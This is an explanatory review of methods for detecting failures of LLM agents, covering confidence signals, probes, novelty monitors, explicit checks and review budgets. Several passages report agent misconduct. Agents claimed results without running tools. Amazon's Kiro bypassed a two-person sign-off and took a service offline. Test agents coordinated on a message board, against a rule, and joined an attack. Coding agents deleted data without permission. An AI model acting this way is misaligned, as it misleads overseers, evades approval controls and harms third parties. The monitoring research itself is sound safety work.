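Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the error does not change. They sampled 15 extra answers to each of many trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

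| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| Same probe plus a second model's activations | 89–95% | 79–88% |

Among the signals that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied across repeated answers and the worst at detecting errors that stayed the same. The probe's performance dropped less on the self-consistent errors, which suggests that the activations contain some evidence of error that repeated answers do not. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so as models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones that sampling cannot detect.

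A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it is able to answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly several times in a row, then asked them again in a different setting, for example after a child's request for help with a school project. Of the answers that became wrong, between 10% and 40% had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

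These confident errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. In one model, they overlapped by 28% between two settings, compared with 5% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size. Instruction-following versions of the models were more confident in their errors. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-following version's errors had one of at least 0.9. *HACK* (2025) also found such errors in larger and instruction-following models. A harmless change in how a customer phrases a request can therefore lead an agent to make a confident mistake on a task it passed in testing.

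### Confidence over a whole task

Most tests of these signals use single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to fix 100 software problems and had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the task | AUROC before the task | AUROC after the task |
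|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three models were badly overconfident, and they were no better at telling success from failure after seeing the finished work. The small decline in AUROC could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers give too little weight to a problem's difficulty when the fix looks plausible. In one case, the reviewer's estimated chance of success was 45% before the task, because the agent might not find the name of a required setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw tidy code, but the fix failed.

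Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates of success. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones, which would help detect errors, but the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, they fell by about the same amount on both, so they were no better at separating failed tasks from solved ones. A standard recalibration, which maps the old estimates to new ones, corrected GPT's average overconfidence better than the instruction to look for bugs did.

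Asking several models for a forecast did not help either. Before the tasks began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model helps, because they trained a probe on the second model's activations using labelled answers. Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions without such training, and all three models predicted success too often.

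Stated confidence worked much better on research questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models search the web and read pages to answer difficult questions, and give a confidence score at every step. The score at the last step separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 85%. Token probabilities were less reliable, especially for the largest model, Kimi K2.6. For that model, perplexity, the inverse of the average token probability, scored between 53% and 58%, while stated confidence scored between 79% and 82%. Stated confidence probably worked better here than on the software tasks because a search agent can see whether it has found a page that fits all the clues, whereas a reviewer who cannot run the code has no such evidence.

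However, the signals gave little warning before the end of a run. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 60%, and at 90% of the run all were still below 70%. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in an abandoned search is a poor guide to how the next one will go. A trained classifier that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its last confidence score to decide whether to start again. That is reasonable for research, where a failed attempt only wastes computation, but it is too late if the agent has already paid out a refund.

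As with classifiers, better calibration does not guarantee better detection. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run, such as how confidence changed between steps, and fitted a simple model to predict success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the expected calibration error was 66% for the agent's stated confidence and 3% for the fitted model. The AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. The fitted model had mostly learned that the agent usually fails on these questions.

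### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can predict failures well without detecting anything wrong in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. If every run is scored by its task's failure rate, the score has an AUROC of 90% over all 20 runs but only 50% within either task, because all ten runs of a task get the same score.

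In larger collections, nearly all pairs of a failed and a successful run come from different tasks or different models, so the overall AUROC mostly measures how well a score separates hard tasks from easy ones. On one collection of 80,000 runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task had an overall AUROC of 94.5%. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had an overall AUROC of 69%, but only 54% within tasks. The within-task AUROC rose to 65% after 20 turns, but on another collection it stayed at about 50%.

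Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator decide whether to give it to a stronger model or a person, but not whether to stop a particular attempt. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 84% to 93%. The early monitors reached 50% to 55%.

Probes that read a model's activations may also predict failure partly by recognising hard tasks. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on small models playing a crafting game and shopping on a simulated website. In the first round, a score based on the agent's visible behaviour was barely better than guessing, while the probes did as well as that score did two or three rounds later. Stopping the runs with the worst probe scores cut the generated text by up to 60% while letting about 90% of the successful runs finish. Ruan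 and colleagues tested the probes on tasks that were not in the training data, but a probe can still recognise that a new task is hard. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same software task, which keeps difficulty constant, probes predicted the outcome poorly early in the run.

Training an agent to state its confidence more accurately seems to have a similar effect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent in a simulated household for confidence that matched the outcome. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. Li, Yu and colleagues also compared answers to different questions when they measured 85% for stated confidence, so some of that result may come from recognising hard questions.

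### Error signals on new tasks

A trained error detector can fail when the task is unfamiliar. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several detectors that use activations to find unsupported statements. Outside their training data, the detectors performed close to chance, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure, and specialised methods had no clear advantage over simple probes. The detectors had probably learned peculiarities of a dataset instead of a general sign of error.

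Tan and colleagues' probes did better, keeping AUROCs of 69% or more when moved between two sets of questions. Both sets ask for short factual answers, which may make the transfer easier. A developer therefore cannot assume that a probe will either work or fail on a new kind of task.

When Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to token-probability features from simple factual questions and applied it to questions that require several facts, it did slightly better than a model fitted directly on the new questions. When they fitted it on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, ranking performance was unchanged, with an AUROC of 64% either way, but the calibration error rose from 3% to 50%. A threshold of 0.8, for example, would have meant something very different on the new questions. A novelty alarm can therefore be useful even if it never catches an error, because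 it warns the operator that the error detector's threshold may no longer be valid.

### Distances from recorded runs

To compare a run with healthy ones, a monitor first converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It can then apply the distance measures used for images, such as the Mahalanobis distance. An operator with access to the model can use its activations in place of embeddings.

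Averaging the embeddings over a run makes one strange step hard to see and discards the order of the steps. For example, an agent that issues a refund before looking up the purchase takes two ordinary steps in the wrong order. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a network to match plans to their tasks and to reconstruct normal plans step by step. A poor match suggests that the plan is wrong for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the plan is malformed. On test sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal plans, the network's F1 was between 88% and 94%. Standard methods on embeddings reached at most 69%, little better than the 67% that flagging every plan would score.

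Researchers often create abnormal runs for such tests by altering good ones. *TrajAD* (2026) changes a step in a correct run and lets the run continue from there. General-purpose language models had difficulty distinguishing the altered runs from normal ones, and a specially trained detector did better. Researchers know where the problem begins in an altered run, but natural failures may look different.

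### Monitors that know only healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors on artificial and natural failures, using 2,823 runs, mainly by small open models. The monitors learned only from healthy runs. For each step, they received a compressed form of the text, the token probabilities, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called, how long it took and whether it returned an error.

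The main monitor predicts the next step from the previous ones and measures how far the prediction is off. It then adds up the surprises:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ),

where z_t is the surprise at step t relative to healthy runs and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With κ = 0.5, a single surprise of 2 raises the sum to 1.5, and three normal steps with z = 0 bring it back to zero. Six consecutive surprises of only 1 raise it to 3. As in the robot monitors, the threshold comes from the highest sums in healthy runs, which limits false alarms over many steps.

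Dubey first caused failures deliberately. The table gives the share that the monitor caught in different deployments.

| Artificial failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
| Agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five deployments |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

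The monitor was good at detecting unusual behaviour but poor at detecting bad content. An agent that summarises the wrong document takes the same steps as one that summarises the right one. Adding measurements of the content, such as how well a search result matches the query, raised the share of content failures caught from 27% to 58%. Leaving out token probabilities made no measurable difference, so the monitor was in effect only a novelty detector.

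The monitors did badly on spontaneous failures. In 30 runs with a setting that makes the model's choices more random, 11 failed: the agent stopped without an answer in seven, invented figures in three, and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitors caught one of the three runs with invented figures. They distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance, with AUROCs between 31% and 42%. Even after Dubey refitted them to healthy runs with the same setting, they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few to estimate rates precisely. A follow-up with 55 runs produced only two invented results, and Dubey draws no conclusion from it about detection.

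The result was similar on a larger collection of 1,882 runs from outside the study. The monitor had an AUROC of 74.5%, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of failures, about what random alarms would catch. Most of these runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time for surprises to add up. On a collection of unsafe runs, the monitor caught 51% of those where the agent used excessive permissions, but only 4% of those where the agent gave inaccurate information.

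As a deployment-based definition of novelty predicts, a monitor fitted to one model's runs performed poorly when another model replaced it in the agent. The monitor flagged 75% of the new model's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 53%. After Dubey refitted it to healthy runs by the new model, its AUROC rose to 88.5%. An operator of such a monitor therefore has to collect new healthy runs whenever the model or settings change.

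### Comparing a monitor with random abstention

Holding back more answers reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, so even a weak monitor can look effective. Gurram (2026) shows this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* with a monitor that holds back the agent's answer after the second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, which involved calendars, weather, medical records and general knowledge, the monitor abstained on 33.5%. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. If it had chosen the same number of tasks at random, the expected share would have been

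55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%.

Almost 19 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from answering fewer tasks, and only about four came from choosing the right ones.

The tool-error rule was much better than the number rule at catching wrong answers. Without a monitor, the same agent was wrong on 85% of the tasks where the tool-error rule held back an answer. It was wrong on only 24% of the tasks where the number rule did so, far below its overall error rate of 56%. The number rule therefore mostly held back good answers, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

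Even the four-point gain depended on how Gurram judged the answers. The stored reference answers only described the task, for example "Event deleted", so an answer could match without being correct. Gurram later wrote a stricter test that recomputes what each tool should have returned and checks the agent's calls, their effects and the values in the answer. On the 475 tasks it could check, the agent without a monitor was wrong on 70%. Of the 186 tasks on which the monitor abstained, the agent without a monitor had been wrong on 100, or 54%. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors. The runs with and without the monitor differ partly by chance, but there is no sign that the monitor abstained more often on tasks the agent got wrong.

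The tool-error rule also depended on a defect in the set-up. The agent's instructions did not list the inputs that each tool expects, so the agent often made malformed calls. When Gurram added the list, the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs, and the whole monitor did worse than random. The agent's accuracy rose from 28% to 54.5%, so fixing the instructions was far more useful than monitoring the errors they caused.

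### Valid calls with wrong contents

Gurram also measured a failure that neither rule can detect. In each test run, a program replaced one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong results rose from 52% to 75%. Where the altered call ran without a tool error, the share rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong value and repeat the call correctly.

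The tool-error rule flagged 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered runs of the same tasks. A novelty detector would probably do little better, because a weather request for Manchester is as ordinary as one for London. The agent's confidence may also stay high, since its answer agrees with what the tool returned. A check that compares the call with the customer's request could catch the error directly, for example by testing whether the order number in the shop's refund call matches the one the customer gave.

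In up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool. In nearly all such runs by commercial models, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the program running the agent accepted the answer before executing the call. The number rule missed these cases because there was no tool result to compare with. Checking that the log contains the call would catch them, and refusing an answer until the call has run would prevent many.

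### Checks of completion and tool results

Dubey built checks of this kind. One tests whether the run ended with an actual answer. It flagged all seven of the natural runs that stopped without one and none of the other natural runs. A second recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the run's tool results. A third, the coverage check, tests whether the agent made every call the task required. The table compares the last two checks with the monitor on the same runs.

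| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fitted to healthy runs | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. With 64 healthy runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 5%. In separate runs where the agent was provoked into inventing results, the checks caught all 26 cases.

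Another check tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the failures with corrupted material, nearly always within one step. These checks are specific to the tools and the task, unlike the number rule in Gurram's monitor. That explains their precision, but it also means somebody has to write down what each task requires, which is easy for refunds but hard for open-ended research.

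A second language model can judge runs when nobody has written such rules for them. In Dubey's test, a judge caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every abrupt change of goal but only 18% of failures with corrupted material. On the same data, the monitor caught all the failures with corrupted material.

A specific check also helps with repair. Dubey resumed failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. A plain second attempt succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 45% when the agent was told which check had failed. Adding details of the error, often including the correct total, did not raise the success rate further.

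The next table applies these findings to the shop. The entries for confidence and novelty are expectations based on the studies above, not measurements.

| Failure | Confidence | Novelty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wavers between two sums | likely to catch it | likely to miss it | recompute the sum |
| Agent looks up the same order again and again | uncertain | likely to catch it | limit repeated calls |
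| Agent confidently refunds the list price on a three-for-two offer | likely to miss it | likely to miss it | compare with the payment |
| Agent opens another customer's order | likely to miss it | likely to miss it | compare with the request |
| Agent reports a refund it never made | uncertain | likely to miss it | look for the call in the log |
| Database contains a plausible but wrong price | likely to miss it | likely to miss it | ask the payment provider |

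Even a check that recomputes the refund from the tool results misses the wrong price in the last row, because the agent's arithmetic is correct and the tool result has the right form. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect such a value from the run alone. To detect it, the shop needs a second record of the payment that does not come from the same database as the price.

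## Which matters more for an autonomous agent

An operator with both an error detector and a novelty detector rarely has enough staff to follow up every alarm. Which alarms to review first depends on how often each kind of failure occurs, how much harm it does and what a reviewer can do about it. Researchers have defended three answers, mostly without estimating these factors for a real agent.

### Three positions

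Guérin et al. and Jaeger et al. hold that monitors should aim to detect errors and that novelty is only a proxy for them. Their best argument is that a proxy makes sense when the real goal is hard to measure, but anyone with labelled test data can count the errors a monitor catches. Jaeger et al. make an exception for anomaly detection without an underlying task, where there are no wrong answers to count.

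The obvious reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an agent in daily use produces few labels, and they come late. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search and tools. Operators noticed crashes after 12 minutes on average, but took 4.2 days to notice failures in which the system kept producing normal-looking output. Guérin and colleagues can accept this, because they fit their monitors without any examples of unsafe inputs and regard methods from novelty research as legitimate ways to catch errors. They object only to judging a monitor by how many novel inputs it flags.

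The argument for a separate novelty alarm is that error detectors may be unreliable in new situations. A trained detector needs labelled failures, which do not exist for situations that have not yet occurred. An untrained one relies on the model's confidence, which may mean little on unfamiliar inputs. The monitors of Xu and colleagues and of Dubey avoid the need for labelled failures by learning only from successful runs. However, a novelty detector does not measure whether the agent will cope, which is why some robot monitors flagged every successful run with unfamiliar boxes. A novelty alarm is therefore easier to defend as a warning that the error score may be unreliable than as a prediction of failure.

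Franc and colleagues argue for using both signals, weighted by the share of novel inputs and the losses from each mistake. Their argument seems sound if those numbers are available. They concede that the losses are hard to set, because a wrong answer and a refusal often can't be measured in the same unit. For operators who know the share of novel inputs, they offer a version that replaces the losses with a minimum share of familiar inputs among those accepted. If 2% of inputs are novel, a monitor that accepts everything already reaches 98%, so the minimum has an effect only if it is set higher than that.

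Their rule counts every answered novel input as a failure. An operator can partly correct for this by entering the average loss per novel task. If 60% of novel tasks fail and each failure costs $50, the loss to enter is $30, not $50.

### An invented case with 10,000 tasks

In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, of which 2% are novel. It fails on 60% of the novel tasks and 8% of the familiar ones.

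| | Tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,800 | 784 |
| Novel | 200 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 904 |

The agent is more than seven times as likely to fail on a novel task as on a familiar one, but 87% of its failures are on familiar tasks. A perfect novelty detector flags 120 of the 904 failures, or 13%, along with 80 tasks that the agent completes correctly. An error detector that works only on familiar tasks would flag as many failures by catching 15% of the failures on those tasks.

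Novel failures do as much total harm as familiar ones if each costs 784/120, or about 6.5 times as much. More generally, with a novel share q, the cost ratio at which the two kinds do equal harm is

0.08 (1 − q) / (0.60 q).

| Novel share | Novel failures | Familiar failures | Found by a perfect novelty detector | Cost ratio for equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 792 | 7% | 13.2 |
| 2% | 120 | 784 | 13% | 6.5 |
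| 5% | 300 | 760 | 28% | 2.5 |
| 12% | 720 | 704 | 51% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1,800 | 560 | 76% | 0.3 |

The two kinds are equally common when about 12% of tasks are novel. The share may well be higher for an agent in its first week at a new company, and it is probably far lower for one that has processed the same kind of refund for a year.

Novelty detection also matters more if the agent gets better at routine work. If its failure rate on familiar tasks falls from 8% to 2% and its rate on novel tasks stays at 60%, familiar failures drop to 196. A perfect novelty detector would then find 38% of all failures, and novel failures would do as much total harm as familiar ones if each were only 1.6 times as harmful.

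### Spending 500 reviews

Now suppose staff can review 500 of the 10,000 tasks. The perfect novelty detector flags 200 tasks, of which 60% are failures. The error detector flags only familiar tasks, and 40% of the tasks it flags are failures.

| Tasks reviewed | Failures found |
|---|---|
| 500 at random | 45 |
| 200 novelty flags | 120 |
| 500 error flags | 200 |
| 200 novelty flags and 300 error flags | 240 |

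The best plan reviews novelty flags first, even though novel failures are much rarer. The value of the next review depends on the failure rate among the available flags, not on the total number of failures of that kind. The novelty flags run out after 200 reviews, and the rest of the budget goes to error flags.

This result depends on how long a review takes. Since 60% is 1.5 times 40%, novelty flags lose their advantage if they take more than 1.5 times as long to review as error flags. That could easily happen if, as with the subscription request, someone first has to set a policy. If a novelty review takes three times as long, the budget covers only 166 of them, which would find about 100 failures, half as many as the error flags would. Novelty flags regain the advantage if novel failures are costly enough. If a novel failure costs 6.5 times as much as a familiar one, novelty reviews are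 worth doing first even if they take nine times as long.

The result also depends on the novelty detector being perfect. Familiar tasks outnumber novel ones by 49 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms can fill most of the list with familiar tasks. A detector that catches 60% of novel tasks and flags 5% of familiar ones produces 610 flags, 490 of them for familiar tasks. If those familiar tasks fail at the usual 8%, only 18% of the flags are failures. To match the error detector's 40%, the novelty detector could flag no more than about 0.8% of familiar tasks. The usual threshold in research, which flags 5% of familiar inputs, would flag far too many for this agent.

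Reviewers miss failures too. If they caught only 55%, as Dubey's language-model judge did, the best plan in the table would stop about 130 failures instead of 240.

### What the failure records contain

A real operator would want to replace the invented figures with measured ones, but the main public records of agent failures do not provide them, because they do not separate familiar situations from novel ones. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) sorts 199 incidents by setting and root cause. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 incidents by the stage at which the interaction with people broke down and by how independently the agent was acting. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) divides 1,593 failure records by type, workflow stage and capability, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) divides 62 incidents by layer of control.

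Even with such a label, a list of incidents would not be enough to calculate failure rates, because it leaves out the tasks that went well. If 20% of incidents involved novel tasks, the agents might have met few novel tasks and failed at most of them, or met many and failed at few.

The records contain indirect evidence that ordinary work causes much of the harm. Of the 72 incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker. The agents were doing their assigned tasks and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that used the same database as the live website. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in reports about coding tools. More than 65% arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, which are everyday jobs for a coding agent.

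An agent can do a familiar task in an unfamiliar environment. Fixing a bug is routine, but the agent may never have worked in a repository where running the tests deletes customer records. Someone who labels incidents by task would call that case familiar, while someone who compares the environment with the agent's past runs might call it novel. Because the label depends on the method, the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

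Paul and Nandy come closest to counting changes in inputs. A shift between the queries users send and the documents the system searches caused 7.3% of their 150 incidents. Outdated search indexes caused another 10.7%, and changed data formats in tools caused 5.3%. The share caused by novelty therefore ranges from 7.3% to 23%, depending on whether the definition covers only the first cause or all three. Most of these incidents came from open-source projects. All had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted staff, so the figures may not hold for failures that nobody noticed.

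### Actions that cannot be undone

Counting failures gives a wrong $20 refund the same weight as a deleted database. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations, meaning commands that permanently delete data or code without permission, in 134 of their 547 incidents, and rated 326 incidents as high or critical in severity. Data loss was the most common real-world harm in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection, with 32 of 72 cases.

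When the possible loss is very large, neither detector can give enough assurance. If a review costs $2, an operator following Chow's rule would skip it for a $20 refund when the chance of failure is below 10%. If the possible loss is $2,000, the chance of failure must be below 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is that low, an operator needs about 3,000 comparable tasks without a failure. Few operators have such a record for a rare action, and none has one for a novel action.

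A rule about the action itself avoids this problem. For example, a rule can require approval before the agent deletes a database, no matter how confident the agent is or how ordinary the request looks. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that agents need real-time monitoring because their actions cause harm directly. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the paper matches the amount of monitoring to an action's stakes and reversibility.

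Wang, Alam and colleagues tested user approval in offline reconstructions of reported incidents. When the user had to confirm actions, none of the five current models tested caused harm. However, the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and a tired employee may be less careful. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny.

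Approval also has to be impossible to bypass. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights and got around a rule that two people must sign off on changes. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

### The same mistake in many copies

Companies often run many copies of one agent, so a confident mistake on a familiar task can occur wherever the same conditions arise. Wang, Alam and colleagues reran 15 of their reconstructions 30 times each with one model. Harm recurred in every reconstruction where it had occurred before, though not in every run, and in none of the others. The harm was clearly tied to particular situations.

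Repetition makes such mistakes more harmful but easier to find. Suppose 200 of the 784 familiar failures in the invented case are the same three-for-two error, which affects 2% of all tasks. A random sample of 150 finished tasks has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Once a reviewer recognises it, the shop can correct the rule and prevent 200 failures a month, although a count of failures found would include only one from that review.

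Copies can also affect each other in a situation that nobody tested. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the start of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the recreation, 35 of 70 agents lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 asked for the key there. When the file listed a read-only service, no agent posted. In another version, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents. One overlooked detail thus affected many agents at once, and a monitor that examined each agent separately could have missed the pattern.

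### Past logs and situations that no log contains

Familiar failures leave records that staff can search later. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a coding agent that chose a database at $375 a month for a small development project. The developer noticed only after six months, when the bill reached $2,400. Comparing spending with project size each month would have exposed the mistake much earlier, without a live detector. Searching past logs, however, could not have warned the shop about its first subscription request.

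*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant agent for eight weeks and documented 22 failures that raised no useful alarm. A person reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of them. In one case, the system stored a web server's error page as news, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face. Wu's automated audits had prevented none of the 15 failures examined in a later review, but checks written after the failures blocked 87% of repeats.

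The zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the cases. The study included a failure only if the automated checks had raised no alert, so it left out any failure they had prevented. The finding on repeats is more informative, although it comes from one system that its own developer evaluated. It supports using audits and fixed checks against known mistakes.

Given that division of labour, live monitoring should give novelty more weight than its share of failures suggests. If audits can gradually remove recurring familiar errors, the live monitor should be judged by what it adds to them. But an audit can prevent only later failures, so a familiar mistake that could empty a customer's account still needs a live check.

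### Check the answer, or stop and ask

An error alarm calls for checking the answer, then correcting it or retrying. Dubey's method of repairing failed runs raised the overall task success rate from 52% to 73% with about one extra model call per run.

When a novelty alarm goes off, there is often no correct answer to check the agent's behavior against, because nobody has yet decided what it should do. Trying again is unlikely to help if the agent lacks the relevant rule. The agent should pause before any action it cannot undo and ask someone with the authority to set a policy.

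| Alarm | What to do with the task | What to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | check the result, then correct or retry | fix the rule or tool if the mistake recurs |
| Novelty only | continue with reversible steps; ask before others | add the case to the tests and the familiar records |
| Both | stop and ask | write a policy before allowing similar tasks |
| Neither | let the task finish | include it in random audits |

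The content of an alarm matters as well. After each tool result, Wang, Alam and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. The warning lowered the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. The messages went to the agents, not to human reviewers, but the results suggest that a notice only that something is unusual may change little. Writing a useful warning requires knowing the hazard, which is easier for a recurring error than for a new situation.

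Stopping to ask for help can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and mobile networks. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed replies.

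The cars could handle a single dark traffic light, but so many of them had never faced dark lights at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

Suppose twenty reviewers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. That is plenty for 1,000 cars that each ask once an hour at different times, but if all the cars ask at once, the last one waits 50 minutes. A change in the world can trigger all the cars' novelty alarms together, so the average request rate is a poor guide to how many reviewers those alarms require.

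Operators can give each agent a safe default for when nobody replies. A refund agent might leave the payment pending, but stopping may be the wrong default for a car in the middle of a junction. Operators can also group similar alarms, ask a person one question about them, and send the answer to every copy of the agent. Because a wrong answer would also reach every copy, the operator should try the answer on a few tasks first.
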